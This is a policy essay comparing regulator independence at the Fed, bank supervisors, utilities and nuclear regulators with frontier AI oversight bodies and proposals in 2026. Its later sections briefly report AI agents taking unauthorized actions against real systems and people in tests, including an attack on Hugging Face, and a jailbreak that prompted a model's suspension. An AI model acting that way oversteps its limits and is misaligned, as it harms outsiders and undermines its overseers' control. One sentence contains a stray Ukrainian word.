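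### A president's pressure on the Federal Reserve

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) follows one central bank for more than 80 years instead of comparing countries. Drechsel went through the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of them, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years.

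A president may meet the Federal Reserve's chair just to ask about a recession, so the number of meetings alone doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel therefore relies on an episode in which the motive is well documented. Nixon wanted a strong economy before the 1972 election and met the chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. White House recordings show Nixon asking an adviser whether he had pushed Burns as far as he could on the money supply. Burns mentioned in his diary a stern letter from Nixon urging him to expand the money supply.

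The votes of the committee that sets interest rates suggest that Burns gave in to Nixon. Between Burns's appointment and Nixon's re-election, members cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy than the committee adopted. Between the re-election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of the 17 dissents were for looser policy.

Drechsel puts the meetings into a statistical model with interest rates, prices, output and government finances. In the model, a "political pressure shock" is an unexpected event that increases meetings, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and that accounts for most of the jump in meetings in late 1971. A shock of ten extra meetings in a quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. Half of Nixon's pressure over six months would be 17 meetings, which gives

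1.7 × 4% = 6.8%.

Drechsel detects no gain in output from the extra inflation, as his estimates centre on zero. This is close to what the theory of time inconsistency predicts when people expect a government to give in to the temptation to inflate. Political pressure also raised expected inflation more than an ordinary interest rate cut did, probably because newspapers reported on it. If a president openly pressured an AI regulator over one model, developers might likewise conclude that the standards for later models had become negotiable.

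The estimates are uncertain, and those for output range too widely to rule out a sizeable gain or loss. The model also assumes that prices rise at first, but not that they stay higher. An earlier version of the paper, Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the price rise above 8%.

A more serious difficulty is that much else happened in the early 1970s. Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold in August 1971, and Handlan's *Discussion* (2024), a set of comments on the earlier version, points to the decade's many other shocks. To address this, Drechsel estimates a general inflationary shock for 1971 without using the meetings. Its effect on prices fades quickly, while the effect of the pressure shock lasts. He also gets similar results when he adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s. These results make it less likely that he has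 mistaken some other event of 1971 for political pressure, but he can't rule it out.

The Federal Reserve had much the same legal protection under Nixon as under Clinton, so the study is evidence about independence in practice. It suggests that a president with a sympathetic chair can get around that protection without firing anyone.

### Two examiners for the same bank

The study closest to an experiment comes from banking. Many American banks hold state charters, and both state and federal officials supervise them. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns examining most of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the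 same banks between 1996 and 2010.

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble). Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. Federal examiners also made 69% of the more serious downgrades, to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

Banks also held more capital, recorded more bad loans and reported lower profits after a federal examination, but their lending grew no more slowly. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the examination, which suggests that banks prepared for tougher scrutiny.

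Most comparisons of regulators are distorted because banks can choose their charter, and a weak bank may choose one that brings a lenient supervisor. Here the rotation schedule determined which regulator examined a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition, so the difference in ratings must come mostly from the examiners.

It is less clear which difference between the examiners matters. Federal examiners are further from local politics, but they may also have more training and larger budgets. State supervisors charge banks for examinations, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't. The FDIC also has to compensate depositors when a bank fails, which gives it a nonpolitical reason to be strict.

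To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues looked at where and when the gap between the two was widest. They measured each influence by the effect of a typical variation in it (one standard deviation):

| Change in the state | Effect on state examiners' leniency compared with federal examiners |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | About 50% more lenient |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% more lenient |
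| Less spending on training | About 10% more lenient |
| Fewer examiners moving on to jobs in finance | About 25% more lenient |

Unemployment had the largest effect, as one would expect if state examiners were trying to protect local jobs. The last row is evidence against the revolving door as an explanation, because states where more examiners got jobs in finance were stricter. If examiners had been lenient in order to win those jobs, these states should have been more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues think examiners who could find other jobs were better at their work.

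The rotation schedule did not assign unemployment or training budgets, so the evidence about their effects is weaker than the evidence from the rotation itself. Concern for local jobs also isn't the same as obedience to a governor, since an examiner who had never spoken to a politician might believe that closing a bank would deepen a recession. The study therefore isolates the effect of who examines a bank very well and the effect of local economic pressure fairly well, but it provides little evidence about direct political instructions.

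CSBS (2012), the state supervisors' professional association, objected strongly to an earlier draft in an open letter. It said that state and federal examiners often take part in the same examination and share their conclusions before a downgrade. This is a fair correction to the picture of two separate examiners, but it doesn't explain the results, because cooperation should make the ratings more alike.

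CSBS made a better point when it said that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate. State examiners may know, for example, that a local employer is about to reopen or that a bank's managers have dealt with bad loans before. The rotation shows how much the two regulators' ratings differ, but the correct rating could be higher than both, lower than both, or in between.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to settle this by looking at what happened to the banks. In states with a wider gap, more banks failed, banks repaid less of the government money they had received during the financial crisis, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts. But a weak local economy could have caused both the failures and the leniency.

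Agarwal and colleagues also found that a bank was about 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners in the past. But a problem bank is one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so this test partly uses examiners' later opinions to check their earlier ones. The evidence as a whole makes it more likely that state examiners were too lenient than that federal examiners were too strict, but the researchers accept that it can't prove this.

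Federal and state officials often both examined a bank every year before they began taking turns. Banks that moved to this rotation got better ratings than similar banks whose supervision didn't change. Sharing the work saved money but made oversight more lenient, because the stricter supervisor came only half as often. A country that divided AI testing between a strict body and a lenient one could see a similar effect.

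However, governments could copy the study's design. Two public testing bodies could take turns assessing each developer's new models, in an order fixed in advance, and researchers could measure how much more lenient one was than the other. Gathering enough data would take a long time. If six developers each released four important models a year, there would be only 24 assessments a year, whereas the banking study covered thousands of banks.

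### Utilities and competition authorities

Independent regulators of power and telephone companies exist partly to reassure investors. When Britain sold its telephone company in 1984, it also set up a regulator, because shareholders would have had less trust in a minister to keep prices fair to them. British law later required energy regulators to protect "both existing and future consumers". Levine and colleagues explain that this kind of wording is meant to stop a regulator from pleasing current customers with prices too low to pay for future equipment.

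*Independent Agencies, Political Interference, and Firm Investment* (Carlo Cambini and Laura Rondi, 2017) tested whether independent regulation encourages investment. It followed about 80 listed European utilities from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when many countries created independent agencies. Companies invested more once they had an independent regulator, but political interference weakened the effect. We would expect both findings from the hold-up problem.

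The main reason to doubt that independent regulators raised investment is that European governments often created them while also selling state-owned companies and opening markets to competition. Either change could raise investment without an independent regulator. Scott Wallsten's *Does Sequencing Matter?* (2002) covers telephone companies in 200 countries from 1985 to 1999. Countries that set up a separate regulator before privatizing the telephone company got more investment and more telephone lines than countries that did not, and investors paid more for the company. This suggests that the regulator itself had some effect, although countries that set one up first may also be better governed in other ways.

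More investment also isn't always better, because customers may be paying too much for it. Bortolotti, Cambini, Rondi and Spiegel, in *Capital Structure and Regulation* (2011), found that privately controlled European utilities borrowed more when they had an independent regulator, and that companies with more debt then obtained higher prices. A probable reason is that regulators don't want to bankrupt a heavily indebted company by setting prices too low.

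An AI developer could try something similar by signing contracts with hospitals and banks before its model has passed a review. The regulator would then know that rejecting the model would disrupt the hospitals' and banks' work.

The quality of a regulator's decisions is harder to observe than how much companies invest. Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty tried to measure it in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018). They compared the competition authorities of 30 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, using ratings from the trade publication *Global Competition Review*. Authorities with more formal independence received higher ratings, as did those with more staff, wider powers and a more capable civil service around them.

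Koop and Hanretty found that formal accountability to politicians, such as a duty to report to parliament, made no measurable difference. They had expected it to help, because an independent regulator with nobody watching might become lazy. Accountability could still be useful, since competition authorities also have to defend their decisions in court and before well-informed lawyers, which may already keep them careful.

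The weak point of the ratings in Koop and Hanretty's study is that they draw on the opinions of competition lawyers, who may admire independence for its own sake or prefer an authority that gives them plenty of work. The study also compares countries, so good government in general could produce both independent authorities and good decisions. Koop and Hanretty reduce this problem by taking the quality of the civil service into account. Their study comes closest to testing whether independence leads to better decisions, but its result depends on the ratings being reliable.

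### Japan before and after Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating the industry and promoting it. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down.

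The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that struck was more than twice as high. In 2008 TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it treated the figure as unproven and gave it to the regulator only four days before the disaster. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the site and had not made TEPCO act. The commission called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

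Another plant with the same regulator, Onagawa, was closer to the earthquake and survived. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea. A lenient regulator leaves safety to each company's judgement, which may be good enough to prevent a disaster.

In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law allows their dismissal only on stated grounds. It also restricts staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority issued much stricter rules in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones.

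Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has been willing to impose large costs. In 2020, a reactor at Sendai had to shut down because its owner missed a deadline to build a backup control centre for use in a terrorist attack. In November 2024, the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2024. The review of one reactor at Tomari took 12 years.

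Independence may not explain all this, because the accident also changed much else. Voters turned against nuclear power, judges ordered some reactors to stop, and local governors could withhold their agreement to a restart. A regulator inside the old ministry would probably have become stricter too. With only one reform in one country to study, nobody can separate the effect of the new structure from that of the disaster that led to it.

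Caution about nuclear power also led to deaths. After the accident, Japan replaced nuclear power with more expensive imported fuel, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. That is more than its figure for deaths from the accident itself, nearly all of which came from the evacuation. The new authority can't be responsible for most of the cold-weather deaths, because the reactors were already idle when it opened and it had no rules for restarting them until July 2013. But the estimate shows that caution can cause many deaths that are easy to overlook.

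Political pressure has returned as fear of an accident has faded. In February 2023, the authority approved a change that the government wanted, allowing some reactors to operate for more than 60 years. It usually decides by consensus, but this vote was four to one. The dissenting commissioner, Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific knowledge justified the change. The episode resembles that of the Federal Reserve in 1971, when a regulator with strong legal protection moved towards what the government wanted, although the other four commissioners may simply have disagreed with Ishiwatari as experts.

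### The American regulator accused of excessive caution

The United States separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation almost 40 years before Japan did. The Atomic Energy Commission had done both jobs since the 1950s, and critics said its wish to see nuclear power succeed made it careless about safety. In 1975, its regulatory work passed to the new, independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five members serving five-year terms.

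Critics now accuse the NRC of the opposite bias. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump criticized the commission for trying to remove tiny risks without considering the harm of going without nuclear power. The order states that 133 of the reactors the United States authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. It requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

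The charge is plausible because the NRC, like the FDA, gets more blame for a harmful approval than for a needless delay. Applicants also pay for its reviews by the hour, so the NRC doesn't bear the cost of a longer review. The company NuScale has said it spent about $500 million designing a small reactor and preparing its application for design certification. Congress accepted part of the criticism in 2024, when it passed a bipartisan law requiring the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

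The best defence of the NRC is that companies stopped wanting reactors. American utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. The NRC also issued some of the 133 permits, since it opened three years before the end of the period they cover.

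Later approvals support this defence. Between 2012 and 2018, the NRC issued licences for 14 large new reactors. Companies have completed two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, at more than twice the original cost estimate. The NRC licensed the other 12 too, so it can't be the only reason they haven't been built.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules may have helped make nuclear plants unaffordable. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), traced more than half of the rise in American plant construction costs from 1976 to 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. Some of the extra supervision was probably there to satisfy safety inspectors, so the costs of regulation can't be cleanly separated from the rest. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained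 only part of that increase.

The NRC has also been too lenient. In 2001, it wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year and check for cracks, but let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to limit the owner's financial losses.

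The charge that the NRC is too cautious is more convincing for new reactor designs than for existing plants. The agency has renewed the licences of most existing reactors for another 20 years. The owner of an existing plant loses money every day it is shut, and complains, while an unbuilt design has no customers and few workers to defend it. The same imbalance could appear in AI, where a regulator might be too lenient with a model that thousands of companies already use and too strict with an unfamiliar one that might be safer.

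France's nuclear regulator remained part of the government until 2006. By then the country had built 58 reactors, most of them in about 20 years. But a single state-owned electricity company built the same few designs repeatedly, so France's speed is weak evidence for political control of safety regulation.

### Which of these fields is most like frontier AI

Some of these cases are better evidence about AI regulation than others, so the table lists the fields from most to least similar to AI. Similarity is judged by how soon a regulator learns of its mistakes, whether it has a measurable target, how many firms it oversees, how fast the technology changes, and how much the state values the industry.

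| Field | When mistakes become clear | Measurable target | Firms | Speed of change | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Days for minor faults, perhaps never for catastrophic risks | None agreed | A handful | Months | Very high |
| Nuclear safety | Decades between severe accidents | Partly: calculated risk of core damage | A few dozen at most | Decades | High |
| Bank supervision | Years, mostly in recessions | Partly: ratings and failures | Thousands | Years | High for the largest banks |
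| Competition | Years, and often disputed | None agreed | Few in each case | Fast in digital markets | Usually moderate |
| Utilities | Months for prices, years for investment | Prices and investment | Few | Slow | Moderate to high |
| Central banking | Months to a few years | Inflation | None in setting interest rates | Slow | High |

Nuclear safety is the first case because the industry resembles AI in three ways: severe accidents are rare, a few firms run it, and governments want it for strategic reasons. The biggest difference is that AI models are replaced much faster than reactors. If a model is replaced after six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of its useful life. A sixth of a reactor's 60-year life is ten years. A level of caution that the nuclear industry could survive might therefore keep a frontier model off the market until it was obsolete.

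Bank supervision is the second-closest comparison to AI safety regulation. Bank examiners rely on confidential information from the company and have to act before anything has gone wrong, much as AI testers would. A large bank can also be too important for a government to close. The comparison is limited because there are thousands of banks, and recessions test examiners' judgement every decade or so.

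Competition authorities resemble an AI regulator because they make a few large, contested decisions, often about the same technology companies. They are a weaker comparison than bank supervisors because a bad merger rarely threatens lives or the whole economy. Utility regulators also oversee few firms, but unlike AI developers, utilities have equipment that lasts for decades and customers who can see the price. Research on utility regulation is most useful for judging whether AI developers will invest if they expect the government to change the terms later.

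This section covers central banking last because it resembles AI regulation least, although it має the strongest evidence and supporters of independence cite it most often. An AI regulator would lack a central bank's measurable target and quick feedback. The two nuclear regulators are the closest match, but their case histories can't show how much independence contributed.

Presidents might want a powerful new AI model before a rival country has one about as badly as they want low interest rates before an election. So Nixon's pressure on Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns is a better guide to how an AI regulator might be treated than the average inflation rates of 16 countries.

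## Who oversees frontier AI in 2026 and how independent they are

None of the main bodies that oversee frontier AI has the legal protection that the Federal Reserve had when Nixon pressured Arthur Burns. Most are offices inside ordinary government departments. The ones that specialize in testing models can't keep a model off the market, and in the United States the officials who can do so work for the president.

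### The existing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models, often before release. CAISI does similar work for the US government. The EU AI Office enforces the parts of the AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. California and New York have passed laws regulating the largest developers, although New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

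| Body | Who chooses and can remove its head | Who pays | Can it stop a release? | Can it publish without permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Its department, under civil service rules | Taxpayers | No | It has no legal right to |
| US CAISI | The Commerce Department | Taxpayers | No | It has no legal right to |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The EU budget | Not in advance, but it can seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | No, it is part of the Commission |
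| California: emergency services office and attorney general | The governor for the office; voters for the attorney general | Taxpayers | No | State law requires a yearly summary of incidents from 2027 |
| New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services | The governor, for the department's head | The department, which charges the firms it regulates | No | State law requires a yearly report |

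British ministers set up the AI Security Institute without an act of Parliament, so they could also close it or change its mission without one. Civil service rules make it hard to sack a director over an unwelcome report, but the department can move the director to another job. The institute has no legal right to examine models. Developers give it access voluntarily and could stop if they disliked its reports.

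CAISI has the same weaknesses. In September 2025 it evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding suited a government that wants American AI to win, so it is weak evidence about the center's independence. A critical report on a company close to the president would be stronger evidence.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the five. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from national governments. But the Commission both promotes and regulates Europe's AI industry, much as Japan's economy ministry did with nuclear power before Fukushima.

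The state schemes are more independent of the president than any federal body, but they have little power over releases. They mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer that earns $5 million from each day of sales, as in the earlier illustrations, would earn that much in about five hours.

### Direct control from the White House

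Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 put the president closer still to the companies. On 29 September the heads of five companies and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on models. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

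Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four senior officials who report to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists the other three as the Pentagon's technology chief, the head of the federal personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The commission was independent by law until the Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter*.

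The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the government should play, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). Its first stated purpose is to keep America ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said. A body that must keep America ahead and also judge whether AI developers are being careless has the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission.

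Nothing published in October gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, but by December it was setting deadlines. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by that date, CNA reports. The president has no obvious legal way to penalize a company that misses a deadline, though he could cause it trouble in other ways. Trump has described the approach as "self-policing".

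The industry has also influenced the president's rules. A draft of Executive Order 14409 would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models before their release, but the signed order gives it 30. According to PPC Land (2026), Trump postponed signing the longer version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser. The objections had some merit, because a 90-day review could take up half of a model's useful life. But a president could use the same power to shorten the review for worse reasons.

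### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the suspension in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

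In public, the administration cited national security, saying hostile actors might get around the model's safeguards. But Gizmodo reports that Lutnick didn't mention cybersecurity in his letter, or a meeting with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose researchers had found the jailbreak. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China. The Harvard Law Review points out that his order applied to foreigners of every nationality, and that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

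He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible but the facts murky. At that stage the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security.

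Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the flaws the jailbreak uncovered were minor and already known. Anthropic had worked with the US government and the British institute to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so the government had a chance to raise concerns before hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

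Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require one to (S&P Global, 2026). His department also decided when to end the suspension. When it lifted the suspension on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

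Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Outsiders couldn't check that analysis. Some reporters attributed the reversal to industry criticism and fear that foreign rivals would catch up. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) warns that this is interpretation, not an official explanation. It gives a similar warning about reports, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a China-linked group would exploit the jailbreak.

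The order could have come from honest caution, from hostility to a company that had defied the Pentagon, or from both. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against hostility. But that was a request made before launch, while Anthropic received an order after its model had launched. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The harsher treatment may therefore have been a response to its refusal, which a president could see as a safety problem or as an insult.

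We can't distinguish these motives from a single case. Suppose five developers had models with similar jailbreaks and the government chose one at random to suspend. It would pick its least favourite company one time in five. The probability of picking that company three times in a row would be 1 in 125, so if that happened, favouritism would be a much better explanation than chance.

The episode is better evidence about whether officials were consistent. Anthropic argued that almost no developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. If such jailbreaks are as common as the company says, officials either held Fable 5 to a special standard or soon abandoned the standard they had applied to it. Either would make it hard for developers to know what officials expected of them, whichever way the officials were biased.

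### Unwelcome findings from the British institute

In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. It recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

The findings were awkward for developers, who don't want customers to hear that their agents might attack strangers, and for a government that is courting AI investment and doesn't want to offend developers. They may have been uncomfortable for the institute too, because testers are supposed to keep their experiments away from real people. Their publication is good evidence that a body with almost no formal independence can sometimes report what its government might prefer not to hear. British civil servants'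 tradition of political neutrality may protect the institute more than its legal position suggests.

But a body that suppressed half of its unwelcome findings would still publish the other half. Outsiders would need to know what it had found but not published. The institute could help by announcing in advance which models it will test and when it will report, because people would then notice if a report was missing.

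Publication was also easier because OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts of their own models. Publishing a finding that a developer denied, just before that developer announced a large investment in Britain, would be a harder test of the institute's independence. The institute had no power to approve or refuse a release, so the episode can't show whether it would be lenient or strict with that power.

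### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Many governments have made a choice similar to Britain's. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier AI company, including the European Union. They looked for duties to assess serious risks, ways to evaluate models, bans on dangerous uses or capabilities, and duties to report serious incidents.

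Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

Few jurisdictions have created a regulator specifically for frontier AI. Four in five of the bodies involved had mandates that predated general-purpose AI, and incident reports usually go through channels built for other kinds of regulation. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. Bans were nearly four times as likely to cover uses of an AI system as its capabilities, so officials often can't act until someone misuses it.

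A data protection authority that has been independent for decades may stand up to ministers better than a new AI agency would. Schwab and colleagues studied only documents, so their survey covers the powers governments have given these bodies but not how independent the bodies are in practice.

These governments also have less reason than Washington to protect AI developers, because fewer of the jobs and profits are theirs. But they have less power. A country can keep a model from local customers, but the developer may decide that a small market isn't worth changing the model for. The political scientist Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks such countries should concentrate on how people use AI and stop trying to constrain its development. The United States, China and the EU will probably continue to make most of the important decisions about releases.

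### What Congress might create

Congress has been slow to replace the president's improvised system. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The proposals that followed the November elections are stronger, but most would give more power to the cabinet.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop one |
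|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers licensed by an under secretary of commerce | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody in advance; companies would report incidents | The Department of Homeland Security |
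| Demis Hassabis's standards body | The body itself, with money from the industry | Undecided, though developers would eventually have to take part |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three main bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. It also relies on verifiers whom developers would choose and pay, which worked badly for India's factory inspections. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That would leave the schemes in California and New York as a check on a lenient president.

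Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. A statute would at least let Congress specify the grounds for refusal. But if officials could delay approval without giving reasons, the bill would make it easier to punish a critic.

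The SAFE AI Act is the strongest bill, and in early December it was the only one with formal support from both parties. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI had not released the model whose agents attacked Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improved and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Most of this would begin only after 18 months, so if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, developers could carry on much as before until September 2028, except that the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

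The main objection to giving the Commerce Department so much power is its closeness to the companies. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to the Justice Department. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, Lau and colleagues report. The department says it followed proper procedure in the Megaspeed case, and nobody has proved wrongdoing. But people would have similar suspicions about every release decision made by a minister.

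The AI Kill Switch Act would give a different cabinet department the power to order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this threshold would exempt a new model such as Fable 5, which was three days old when the government acted.

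Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body in July 2026. He took the idea from FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States. Three days after he published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

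*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) says such a body could work but lists serious problems with it. Credit-rating agencies also took money from the companies they rated, and the 2008 financial crisis destroyed much of the public's trust in them. FINRA gives outsiders a majority on its board, but outsiders can develop conflicts of interest too. A body that could examine every company's unreleased models would be a major target for spies, and allied governments might not accept its verdicts.

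The proposed remedy is to split the work. People with no industry money would decide what "safe" means, developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. A developer would have to commit to several years of both funding and access in one agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would create an independent agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It would be more independent of the companies and the Commerce Department than the bodies in the other proposals. But the nuclear commission's record gives critics reason to fear that such an agency would be too strict with new designs. Since *Slaughter*, a president could also probably dismiss its members at will.

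None of these proposals had become law by early December. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the kill switch bill who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive. Democrats have not settled who would lead the work after that. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them.

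### Separating the facts from the decision

One way to limit a politician's bias is to have an independent body test each model and publish its findings, then have an elected official decide whether the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei suggested something similar shortly before the Fable order. In a post quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), he said the government should be able to block a model after a third-party assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

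A published estimate of risk would make the official's judgement visible. Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of in a month, is worth $300 million to the public. The independent body estimates that the earlier release adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a major cyberattack. Releasing it now is worthwhile only if the attack would do less damage than

$300 million / 0.02 = $15 billion.

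A minister who approves the release is in effect judging that the damage would be below $15 billion. Voters can argue about that figure without knowing how to test a model.

The same calculation can reveal favouritism. Suppose the minister then delays a critic's model by a month. The benefits of releasing it are the same, but the body puts the added risk at only 0.5 percentage points. That delay makes sense only if an attack would do more than $60 billion of damage. No single estimate of the damage can justify both decisions, so the minister would have to point to another difference between the models.

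Real risk estimates would be much less precise. If a model completes a simulated attack in 3 of 20 attempts, its observed success rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. With 60 successes in 400 attempts, the range narrows to about 12% to 19%. The chance of a real attack also depends on who has access to the model and how well the targets defend themselves. For catastrophes that have never happened, the body might have to publish its test results and let the minister explain what risk they implied.

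Testers also make choices that depend partly on values, such as how long a simulated attacker may keep trying, whether to switch off the safeguards, and how serious a flaw has to be before it counts. In the Fable case, an independent body could have established quickly whether other models found the same vulnerabilities, but not whether a narrow jailbreak justified taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

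The body's own biases could also distort its findings, since a zealous agency may exaggerate the danger to make ministers act. Publishing the methods would help, especially if another laboratory repeated some of the tests. The choice of outside tester also matters. Amazon, whose research Forecast International describes as ostensibly a third-party assessment, is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so it could have had reasons to play down the flaw or to exaggerate it.

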